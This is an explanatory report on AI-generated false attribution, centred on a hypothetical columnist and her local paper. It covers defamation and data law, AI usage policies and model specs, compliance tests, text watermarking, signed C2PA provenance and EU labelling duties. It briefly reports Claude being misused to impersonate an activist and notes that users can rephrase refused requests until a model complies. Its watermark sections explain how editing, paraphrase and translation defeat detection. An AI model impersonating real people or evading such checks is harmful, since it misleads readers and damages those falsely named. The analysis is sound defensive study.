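Private lawsuits cost money, and some false attributions harm readers more than the person named. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has had a rule against impersonation since April 2024. The rule prohibits falsely posing as a business or government body, or misrepresenting an affiliation with one, in a way that matters to consumers and affects commerce. Violators face civil penalties of more than $50,000 each time, and the FTC can seek refunds for victims. A newspaper counts as a business, so the rule would cover a cloned news site that sells fake subscriptions.

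Ellwood benefits less, because the rule doesn't protect individuals as such. In February 2024 the FTC proposed protecting them too. It also proposed making firms liable if they supply goods or services knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer will use them for impersonation. The second change matters more for AI companies because it could cover a firm that kept serving an obvious forger, though probably not one whose assistant wrote a harmless-looking column for a stranger. With or without these changes, only the FTC can enforce the rule, so the Courier could report a cloned site but not sue under the rule.

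EU data-protection law gives individuals a more direct remedy. Organisations that process personal data must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate, and people can demand corrections. Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, including false information. A false statement such as "Mara Ellwood wrote this column" is therefore personal data, even if the column is harmless.

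The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried this route against OpenAI. In 2024 it complained that ChatGPT had given the wrong birth date for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. In 2025 it filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The answer mixed the false claim with correct details about his family and home town.

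AI companies can reply that they warn users about mistakes, but this is a weak defence because the law requires reasonable steps towards accuracy, not just a warning. Their stronger argument is that a model predicts text and keeps no record about Holmen that anyone could correct. A company can block all answers about a person, as with Turley, but that doesn't correct the error. Regulators can order changes and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law doesn't protect companies' own data, so the Courier can't complain on its own behalf.

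### The five versions of the column

The table shows how each law would apply to Ellwood and the Courier, regardless of where they are. It leaves out dilution because neither name is famous enough. The defamation answers would change if the column made Ellwood confess to taking bribes.

| Legal route | Labelled spoof | Fake clipping | Requested draft | Invented citation | Product advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
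| Defamation | No | No, the column is harmless | No | No, the column is harmless | No, unless the advice makes her look bad |
| US right of publicity | Unlikely, as parody | No, nothing is for sale | No, she consented | Unlikely | Yes, against the app's maker |
| False association (Lanham Act) | No, if readers notice the heading | Unlikely, nothing is for sale | No | Possible for the Courier, against the AI company | Likely for Ellwood, against the app's maker |
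| Section 84 (UK) | No, if readers notice the heading | Yes, against the user | No, she consented | Uncertain | Likely, against the app's maker |
| FTC impersonation rule | No | Unlikely, nothing is for sale | No | Unlikely | Only if the app implies that the Courier endorses it |
| Data accuracy (EU) | No, it states nothing false about her | Possible, against the user | No | Likely, against the AI company | Likely, against the app's maker |

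## What AI companies' rules allow and forbid

Few laws outside Britain clearly cover the fake clipping, but the company whose assistant wrote it can still forbid it. AI companies have two kinds of relevant rules. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's models, and customers who break it can lose access. A behaviour specification describes how the model should act. Published system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything, do this in more detail. Anthropic and OpenAI publish both kinds of rules, and the rules aren't always consistent, even within one company.

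### Who each rule binds

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits text to its models, including Claude app users, companies that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn, restrict or ban suspected violators. OpenAI enforces its policy similarly and lets users appeal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's behaviour specification, covers only the model, while the product around it also includes monitoring and enforcement.

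In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) leaves misuse such as spam and scams mainly to enforcement against accounts, because the harm depends on how people use the text after the conversation ends, which the model usually has no record of.

A usage policy can't stop a model from inventing sources. The student who asked what local critics thought of the water charges had no forbidden purpose, so he broke no rule when the assistant made up a quotation from Mara Ellwood. He would come closer to breaking one by repeating the quotation, because Anthropic bars customers from spreading misleading information about a person and doesn't limit the rule to deliberate deception. But banning him wouldn't stop the model from inventing another quotation for someone else.

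The rules that apply here concern accuracy. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model that isn't confident should look the answer up, hedge, or admit that it can't answer. It should leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need. OpenAI ranks the results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. An invented citation with a headline and a date is a confident wrong answer, so it ranks last. Training a model to do well on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised works against this ranking.

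In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. If the model hasn't memorised the hash, it should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Making one up is a violation. The number in a news article's web address poses the same problem.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises. This is relevant when a user asks why Ellwood wrote a column that someone else wrote.

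### What customers may not do

Anthropic's main clause on false attribution bars customers from impersonating real people or entities to "falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A separate clause on deceptive campaigns explicitly covers both copying a real media outlet and setting up a fake one. Anthropic also forbids planting material that hides where it came from for search engines or AI systems to draw on. That would cover a forged Courier article written for assistants to find, even if no human read it.

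Anthropic's election rules instead forbid customers from creating content that would "falsely appear to come from" a real candidate, official, campaign or news outlet. This clause concerns what the content looks like and doesn't mention the customer's purpose. A realistic Courier endorsement of a mayoral candidate would therefore break the rule even if the customer meant it as a joke and forgot to label it. The clause has no parody exemption of its own, but it doesn't cover an obvious spoof, which wouldn't falsely appear to come from anyone.

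OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are much shorter. They forbid "impersonation", listed after deceit, fraud, scams and spam, but don't define it. They also forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", with photorealistic images and voices as examples. Since these are only examples, OpenAI could argue that a byline counts too. But a likeness is normally how someone looks or sounds, so Ellwood would do better to complain of impersonation.

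The OpenAI policy doesn't mention news outlets or parody. It probably allows labelled spoofs, because its ban on impersonation appears in a passage about manipulating and deceiving people. A short rule can cover tricks that its drafters didn't foresee, but it leaves honest satirists unsure where the limit is.

Anthropic's exemption is clearer, but it also has gaps. The policy doesn't define "clearly disclosed". A spoof diary of Alan Clark named its real writer in capitals, and a judge still found that it misled readers. The policy also leaves open whether a customer remains responsible after someone else crops out the label. Clearly labelled text can still break other rules, because Anthropic forbids using its models to humiliate people, and OpenAI forbids harassment and defamation.

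The table applies both usage policies to the five versions of Ellwood's column.

| Version | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled spoof | Allowed, if the label is clear and the spoof doesn't humiliate her | Probably allowed |
| Fake clipping | Forbidden | Forbidden, as impersonation |
| Requested draft | Allowed, if her paper permits it | Allowed |
| Invented citation | The student breaks no rule by asking | The student breaks no rule by asking |
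| Product advice | Forbidden to the app's maker | Forbidden to the app's maker, who also uses her photograph |

The condition on the draft comes from Anthropic's list of fraudulent and abusive practices, which includes submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". If the Courier forbids AI drafts or requires writers to disclose them, Ellwood could break Anthropic's policy with a column published under her own name. A scientist who signs a review that Claude wrote could also break it. OpenAI's closest rule bars "academic dishonesty", which might apply to the scientist but not to the columnist.

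The policy's changelog shows that until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval before releasing products like the budgeting app to customers. About two weeks after dropping this requirement, OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register their applications. It now relies on monitoring, so it might not notice "advice from Mara Ellwood" in the app until she complained.

Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI may exempt approved partners from particular rules. Neither company gives impersonation as an example of such an exception.

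### What OpenAI asks of its models

Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Most other rules are defaults that developers or users can change.

The rule against lying is one of these defaults. It forbids misleading third parties as well as the user, so it would cover the residents who read the fake clipping. But OpenAI lets users override it with an explicit instruction, so a forger could remove the rule that most directly protects his readers.

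The Spec's example of a permitted fabrication involves a kind of false attribution. A user writing a satirical news article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies an unemployment figure "according to the Ministry of Finance". OpenAI comments that this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The model isn't lying to the user, but a forger who asked for the same figure would also know it was made up. The satirist and the forger differ in what their readers will believe, and the model has to rely on the user's account of that.

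The root rule against helping with illicit behaviour is more likely to apply to the forger. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse and suggest legitimate ways to pursue the claim. A byline is a kind of signature, so the same reasoning should apply to someone who admits he wants to pass off a column as Ellwood's.

If the user doesn't admit to bad intentions, the model should usually assume good ones and comply. OpenAI also forbids the model to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. This spares honest users from questioning, and a liar would give an acceptable answer anyway. But the rule seems to prevent the model from asking whether the user is really Ellwood before writing "my Courier column".

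Developers have similar freedom. In one example, a company builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it not to reveal this. The model should follow that instruction when a user asks, although OpenAI warns that misleading people with its models may break the usage policies. By analogy, a model inside the budgeting app could follow an instruction to write as Ellwood, and the developer would be the one breaking the policies. However, a system rule also requires models to operate within the law, and using Ellwood's name to sell the app probably breaks American publicity law.

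The Spec protects creators' works more firmly than their names. Respecting creators and their intellectual property is a root rule, but its examples involve song lyrics and a paywalled news article, not bylines or imitations of an author's style. OpenAI separately limits models' speech to preset voices, so a model that follows the Spec won't imitate Ellwood's speaking voice, though it may imitate her prose.

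OpenAI has updated the Spec twice since October 2025. Its release notes for December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to the rules on lying, illicit behaviour or creators' rights.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's system prompts are more cautious about real people. Under the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Claude may write creatively about fictional characters but should avoid "content involving real, named public figures" and persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to them. The June prompt for Claude Fable 5 has the same rule in slightly different wording, as shown in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that gives the prompt in English.

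Read literally, the first part of the sentence would forbid a biography, but the rest suggests that Anthropic means creative writing. The rule still makes no exception for satire, labeled text or people who died centuries ago. The wording does leave Claude some discretion, because Claude only "avoids" this content, while the same prompt has absolute prohibitions on other subjects, such as child safety.

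The rule may not protect Ellwood, since the prompt doesn't define "public figure" and a columnist known only in Northport may not count as one. She needs protection at least as much as a famous politician does, because fewer people would notice a forgery or report her denial. A newspaper isn't a public figure, so the rule wouldn't cover a fake Courier report that quoted nobody famous.

Other instructions might stop the Courier forgery. Anthropic lists spoof websites among the malicious code that Claude shouldn't write, even for educational purposes. In context, "spoof websites" means counterfeit sites, such as a copy of the Courier's front page, though the term could also describe satirical ones.

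These prompts apply only to Claude's website and mobile apps. Anthropic notes that they don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The rule on public figures would therefore not apply to the budgeting app, but the app's maker would still have to follow the usage policy.

### Satire that the policy permits and the prompt discourages

Suppose a user of the Claude app wants a sketch in which the prime minister demands a licence for every kettle, and plans to publish it under the heading "Satire". The usage policy allows this, but the system prompt instructs Claude to avoid writing it. The two rules don't conflict, because permission to publish a sketch doesn't oblige Anthropic to supply one. Anthropic similarly notes that a block by its automatic safeguards doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the policy.

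Still, a user who gets a refusal may conclude that the satire itself is forbidden. Another company's product built on Claude doesn't receive this prompt and may write the sketch at once.

The cautious rule has a plausible rationale. Claude can label a text but can't stop people from removing the label, and a fabricated quote from a prime minister can do more damage than one from an invented character. But the rule also covers absurd sketches that nobody would mistake for news.

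Anthropic's prompt instructs Claude to make the best case for almost any position, present it as the case its defenders would make, and end with opposing views. So if a user mainly wants the argument against flat water charges, Claude can make it without inventing a quote for the politician who opposes them. This doesn't help a satirist, who needs the politician in the scene.

### Quoting articles exactly without reproducing them

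A newer instruction makes accurate quotation harder. Simon Willison, who archives Claude's published prompts, compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). He reports that Fable 5.1 should not reproduce lyrics, poems or "passages from books and articles, in whole or in part". He lists no change to the rule on public figures.

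If the student asks Claude for the exact sentence in which Ellwood criticised the charges, an accurate answer has to reproduce part of an article, which the instruction, taken literally, forbids. Claude can safely describe her argument instead, as long as it leaves out the quotation marks. But it might change her words to avoid copying them and still present them as a quotation, which would repeat Perplexity's mistake with Sharon Graham's remark about pay cuts.

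How often this conflict arises depends on what counts as a passage, and one sentence may be too short to count. Claude may also have other instructions on quoting search results. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1, its answers described further blocks of instructions, including citation guidelines, that Anthropic hasn't published. A model's account of its own instructions isn't fully reliable, but if this one is right, outsiders can't tell from the published prompt how Claude should quote a news article.

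The instruction seems to be about copyright. Willison links it to a lawsuit over song lyrics that two music publishers had filed against Anthropic days earlier. The details fit that explanation. Claude may reproduce lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but the exemption doesn't mention old newspaper articles, which historians often need to quote. Claude should also refuse when a user pastes in lyrics one line at a time and says the song is his own.

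OpenAI is more permissive about text that users supply. The Model Spec allows a model to translate, summarise or correct material that a user pastes in, and OpenAI has the model assume that the user has the right to share it. A user who pastes in Ellwood's column could therefore ask for a translation or grammar corrections. The model may not use a title or a link to fetch protected text that the user hasn't supplied.

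The same Claude update may also make forgery harder, although that doesn't appear to be its purpose. It forbids Claude to reproduce logos, including in web pages and drawings that it creates with code. A newspaper's masthead usually contains its logo, so Claude should refuse to draw the top of the fake clipping even if it would write the text. After refusing, Claude also shouldn't recreate the same recognisable design from different elements. The rule could also affect the spoof newspaper, the Northport Complainer, if its masthead looked too much like the Courier's.

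### How well models follow the rules

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of how closely its models follow the Spec. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, graded each answer five times from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short marking guide. An answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

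| Model | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly did better than GPT-4o, though this may be partly because OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older models. The two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking amounts to about 12 conversations and could easily be due to chance. The results don't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, or later models.

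Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test doesn't weight rules by importance or how often they matter in practice, so a badly formatted haiku can count as much as a dangerous answer. The conversations also represent simple everyday use and include no attempts to trick the model. A forger may rephrase a refused request until the model complies.

The test is even less informative about false attribution. It has 596 conversations for 225 points, or fewer than three per point on average. The published scores also cover whole sections of the Spec, so they don't show how often a model refuses to write a fake article under a real news outlet's name, and a model could score 89% overall while writing every forgery users requested.

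OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Spec. It usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation that users create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently in a new situation. For instance, it might learn to refuse forgeries that mention a famous newspaper but still write one under the Northport Courier's name.

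In one known case of misuse, Claude impersonated an Iranian activist in conversations with his contacts, which Anthropic's policy forbids. In another, it refused to name real people as militants for a Russian operator. These examples don't show how often AI assistants refuse such requests, because companies can only publish the cases they catch.

Testers could measure that rate by asking each assistant for the same article under a real outlet's name, an invented name and no name. They would need to vary how well known the outlet is and whether the user reveals a plan to deceive. They should also include clearly labelled spoofs and drafts requested by the named author, because a test containing only forgeries would give a perfect score to an assistant that refused every request involving a real name.

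## Watermarks and signed provenance: what each can prove

Once the fake clipping of Mara Ellwood's column is in the residents' group, the AI company's rules can't help the people reading it, who need a way to check the clipping itself. Two techniques might help, and people often confuse them because both are meant to show where a text came from. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording that helps show whether a particular model wrote the text, while a signed record from the publisher helps show whether the Northport Courier published it.

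Neither answer settles the other, because Ellwood may file a column that an assistant drafted and a forger may write a fake by hand.

| | The Courier published it | The Courier did not publish it |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant wrote it | Ellwood's requested draft | The fake clipping |
| A person wrote it | A column she typed herself | A forgery typed by hand |

A watermark can help a resident tell whether an AI generated the column (the table's rows), but not whether Ellwood stands behind it (the table's columns).

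### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early method. Before the model selects each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list in a way that looks random. It then raises the model's scores for all green tokens by a fixed amount. This makes green tokens more likely, but the model will still usually choose a red token that fits much better. Because the lists change with each preceding token, the text doesn't favour a fixed set of words that readers could notice.

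Anyone with the key can recompute the green list at each position and count the green tokens, without access to the model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list, which is also the expected share of green tokens in unmarked text. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over that expectation, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text, so z measures how surprising the surplus would be if nobody had used the key.

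Suppose γ is 0.25 and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 45%. A passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, then has 90 green tokens instead of the expected 50, and z is 40/6.12, or about 6.5. The detector flags the passage if the threshold is 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about once in 30,000 passages. A 35-token quotation with the same share of green tokens has a z of only about 2.7, so the detector can't flag it, even though the model generated every word. At this watermark strength, a passage needs about 75 tokens to reach the threshold.

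Invented quotations and citations seldom run to more than a sentence or two, so watermarks are of little use against them. A stronger watermark can work on shorter text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z-score above 5 with as few as 35 tokens, using a method that finds more green words by comparing several possible continuations. But a stronger preference for green words also makes the model more likely to choose words that fit less well.

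### Google's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a watermarking method developed at Google DeepMind that can avoid that drawback. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's ordinary probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and ties are broken at random. The winners are paired again with new numbers until one token is left.

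For example, suppose the model is completing "A flat charge is…" and assigns equal probability to "unfair" and "unjust". With two candidates and one round, the software draws one of each word half the time, "unfair" twice a quarter of the time and "unjust" twice a quarter of the time. If the key gives "unfair" a 1 and "unjust" a 0, "unfair" wins 75% of the time. With a different key, or after different words, "unjust" may be the more likely word. Averaged over all keys, each word still appears half the time.

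The detector recomputes the numbers for the words in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, while choices like this one would average 0.625. If only one word is acceptable, all the candidates are the same and the choice carries no signal. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the title of Newton's *Principia* as an example, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". A news report full of names and figures should therefore carry a weaker watermark than an opinion column of the same length.

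Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini since 2024. The company compared user feedback on nearly 20 million responses with and without the watermark and found no difference. Nobody outside Google could check that result, so *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of the software on two open models. On answers to 500 questions, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did.

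Detection was less impressive. When Nemecek and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, it caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did little better than chance on computer code. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a similar detector caught 98% of passages of about 1,000 tokens, the length of a full newspaper column. The two studies used different models, so length may not explain the whole difference.

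Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 and has been adding it to older ones. OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), textGrain combines the randomness of green lists with a sampling method that preserves the model's probabilities on average. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that textGrain detection catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

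### What editing does to a watermark

Replacing a word removes the evidence at that position and changes the green lists that depend on it. Suppose someone replaces a randomly chosen quarter of the words in the 200-token passage. If each list depends on one preceding token, a token keeps its evidence only if neither it nor the token before it has changed, which is true of 0.75², or 56%, of tokens. The share of green tokens falls from 45% to about 36%, and z falls from 6.5 to about 3.7, just below the threshold.

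SynthID-Text and textGrain both look back four tokens, according to Dao and colleagues, so a token keeps its evidence only if five tokens in a row survive. If a quarter of the tokens change, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of tokens would keep their evidence. This helps explain why textGrain's detection rate falls to 17% when a quarter of the words change, as Rijo's headline reports.

Paraphrasing with a second model weakens a watermark much more than light editing does, and translation generally removes it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, note that no strong text watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting the text to remove it. Forgers who run an open model may have no watermark to remove, because they control the software that selects the words. Google's and Anthropic's method works during word selection. Some researchers have instead put watermarks into a model's weights,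 where they are harder to switch off.

The Next Web (2026) concludes that the Claude watermark "catches the honest and misses the deliberate". That is broadly right, though the watermark may also catch careless forgers. CopyCop's operators, for example, left their AI instructions in published articles, and forgers that careless probably don't paraphrase their text to remove a watermark.

### Watermarks that mislead

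People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a correctly detected watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own releases could produce watermarked documents. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, but it confirms that translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. It also acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

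If Ellwood wrote a column in Spanish and had Claude translate it, a detector could flag the whole English version even though the argument is entirely hers. Someone trying to discredit her could also have an assistant reword one of her columns, then present the detector's result as proof that she hadn't written it.

A more skilled forger might imitate the watermark itself. By studying enough marked text, the forger may learn some of the patterns the key produces and write text that a detector wrongly attributes to the model. In a study of marking techniques, the European Commission (2026) included the difficulty of learning and forging a mark among its criteria. Some experimental schemes let anyone check a watermark with a public key that can't be used to forge one.

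### False alarms

A watermark detector with an advertised false-alarm rate of 1% can flag human writing much more often than that. Dao and colleagues explain that many of these guarantees hold only on average over all possible keys, while a company uses one key for everything. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a company that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag one human text in ten.

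If a green list depends only on the preceding word, the same words are green every time they follow "the". An unlucky key can make the second word of many common pairs green, so ordinary English will contain too many green words. Making the list depend on the previous four words largely avoids this problem because the same four words seldom recur, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove by editing.

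Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each method on 12 collections of unmarked text. Their reconstruction of textGrain averaged about 1% false alarms, but with some keys the rate was more than double that. The SynthID detector they tested has no formula for its threshold, so a company has to set it by running the detector on sample text. When they set it using ordinary web pages, every key worked on similar pages, but on Python code the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. They couldn't confirm that Google or Anthropic uses this version of the detector.

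For methods that do have a formula, they recommend a much stricter test. A detector that promises a 1% false-alarm rate should flag a text only if unmarked text would score that high at most 0.0025% of the time. This removed the bad keys and hardly affected textGrain's detection of long passages, but it weakened detection of short ones more.

Even an actual false-positive rate of 1% matters when people wrote most of the texts. Suppose the Courier receives 1,000 readers' letters, 50 of which a model wrote. A detector that catches 80% of those will flag 40 of them and about 10 human-written letters, so about one flag in five is wrong. If the senders of the 50 letters had each changed enough words to cut detection to 17%, the detector would flag only eight or nine of them and still wrongly flag about 10 human-written letters.

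The Courier would also have to check each company's watermark separately, because the companies use different keys and share no detection service. If it used ten detectors, each with an independent 1% false-alarm rate, a letter written by a person would have nearly a 10% chance of setting off at least one.

Outsiders can't easily check the companies' claims. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine whether Claude's text was marked without having the key. He had several Claude models complete sentences containing long numbers and looked for patterns in their choice of the last word. One model that Anthropic lists as marked showed a strong pattern, but it had refused many of the prompts, and the refusals were uneven, so the result was inconclusive under his own rules. Another model began to show a similar pattern after Anthropic added it to the list, while a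 third, also on the list, showed none.

Only a company's own detector can settle such cases. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers and researchers. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* states that researchers will get access to its detector first. The Courier could apply to Anthropic for access, but the residents would have to trust the newspaper's report of the result.

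### How a publisher signs an article

Signed provenance is a record, attached to a text or kept beside it, that shows who issued the text and whether anyone has changed it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. If the Courier followed it, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The paper's software computes a hash of the article, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a different hash.
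2. It puts the hash in a record together with statements about the article, such as who published it and when. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls these statements assertions and the whole bundle a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key that only the Courier holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to produce a signature.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an organisation that has checked the Courier's identity confirms that the public key belongs to the paper.
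5. The reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate, or the organisation that issued it, on a list it trusts.

If a forger alters a signed article or copies its record onto a fake, the hash won't match. But he can sign the fake with his own key, which produces a valid signature under a name like "Northport Courrier". A list of trusted publishers is meant to catch this. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, started one in 2024 with broadcasters including the BBC and Canada's CBC. Someone has to decide who belongs on such a list, and a two-person local paper may not have the time or money to apply.

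The signature shows that someone with the Courier's key issued exactly these words, but not that the words are true or that Ellwood wrote them. If the Port St. Joe Star had signed the column by the invented journalist "Ervin B. Hoskins", the signature would have been genuine, because the paper did publish the column. Someone who stole the paper's key could also sign fakes until the paper cancelled the certificate.

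AI companies use the same technique for a different purpose. Anthropic attaches a signed C2PA record to image files that Claude produces, stating that Claude made or processed them. Readers therefore need to know who signed a record to tell what it proves.

### Signatures on plain text

A provenance record is harder to attach to text than to a photograph, because a photo file has room for extra data and a paragraph pasted into a message doesn't. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, on PyPI, implements the three methods for text in version 2.4 of the C2PA standard. A web page's code can contain the record or link to it. A structured document can hold it in a comment or at the top of the file. For plain text, the software turns the record into a string of invisible characters that people copy along with the words.

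Constable and Hadley (2026) point out that the invisible characters exist to select variant forms of other characters. Using them to store data breaks the rules of Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, even though each character is valid. Their paper, *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, is a background paper for the committee that maintains the standard. The committee had earlier agreed that invisible control characters are generally a poor way to store such information, because they can disrupt searching and the display of text. The C2PA method is designed to avoid those problems, but an app that strips unusual characters would delete the record.

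The C2PA guidance also allows publishers to keep records in a separate online store, which suits formats that can't hold them. A record can include a trusted time-stamp as well. If a councillor claimed that the Courier had rewritten its report after he complained, a time-stamped record of the original could show whether it had.

News organisations have used signed records mainly for photographs and video, and few readers of an ordinary article will see one. Even when a publisher signs its text, the record is often lost when the text is shared.

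| What happens to the text | Watermark | Signed record | Search of the publisher's archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the whole article | Survives | Survives if the app keeps the invisible characters | Finds the article |
| Someone crops it to one sentence | Usually too short to detect | Left behind, or no longer matches | Finds the exact sentence |
| Someone changes a quarter of the words | Much weaker | No longer matches | May find the original for comparison |
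| Someone takes a screenshot | Survives in the words, if someone types them out | Lost | Works from the headline or a phrase |
| Someone paraphrases it | Mostly gone | Lost | May find nothing |

### Why a missing signature proves little

A valid signature is good evidence that an article is genuine, but a missing one may only mean that the outlet didn't sign it or that the record got lost. Suppose one in ten articles circulating under the Courier's name is forged and forgers can't produce a signature the software trusts. The table shows the chance that an unsigned article is a forgery.

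| Genuine articles that reach readers with a working signature | Chance that an unsigned article is forged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

When only a fifth of genuine articles carry a signature, readers can infer almost nothing from a missing one. Even when 90% carry one, treating every unsigned article as fake would be wrong nearly half the time. The first column also depends on how people share articles. If the Courier signed everything but residents only posted screenshots, no genuine article would arrive with a signature, and the first row would apply.

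A partial rollout could hurt small papers. Readers who get used to signatures from national outlets may begin to distrust a local paper that can't afford to sign, even though the missing signature is no evidence against it.

### Asking the archive

A resident with a screenshot of the clipping could instead search the Courier's website for the headline. If the paper's archive is complete, finding nothing is strong evidence of a forgery. If one in ten clippings is forged, as before, and the archive contains 99.9% of the paper's genuine articles, a missing article has a 99% chance of being fake. The search doesn't need a record attached to the text, so it works for screenshots, printed cuttings and articles people only half remember.

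The search would also catch the invented citation, which has no file to sign and is too short to carry a watermark. An assistant could run the search before it credits anything to the Courier, or the student could do it in a minute.

But few archives are complete. Some leave out print-only stories, agency articles, and earlier versions of corrected reports. Removed articles are a particular problem because readers may suspect, as Norway's NRK feared, that the outlet has deleted an embarrassing story. The archive should therefore keep each removed article's headline and dates, except where the law requires the paper to erase them. A paper with a paywall could confirm an article's headline, byline and date without showing the text.

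Readers also need to reach the real archive. Campaigns that clone news sites could also clone the archive's search page, so a link posted beside a forged article can't verify it. When a local paper closes, its website may disappear too, unless a library keeps a copy.

An outlet's archive can show only what that outlet published. If someone credits Ellwood with a remark at a public meeting, the Courier's archive can't show whether she made it. A search that finds no match also doesn't reveal who wrote the forgery, which matters to a platform or an AI company trying to trace a campaign. A watermark may help them if the forger used a model that watermarks its text and didn't change the wording.

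### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places separate duties on the companies that provide AI systems and on the organisations that use them. Providers must mark generated text in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as AI-generated. This duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. It also exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's text.

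Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. This duty does not apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and it has undergone human review or editorial control. The American law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the review must be genuine and documented.

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The extension doesn't cover the other duties in Article 50, according to whyaiman's *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now In Force*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The law also applies to providers outside the EU that offer their systems there.

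The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026) and issued guidelines on 20 July, according to DLA Piper (2026). About 190 organisations signed the code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It accepts watermarks as one way of marking text and commits signatories to provide detection, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish a common test or an independent auditor. The United Nations University reports that the code leaves out passages of fewer than 200 tokens, which would exclude nearly all invented quotations.

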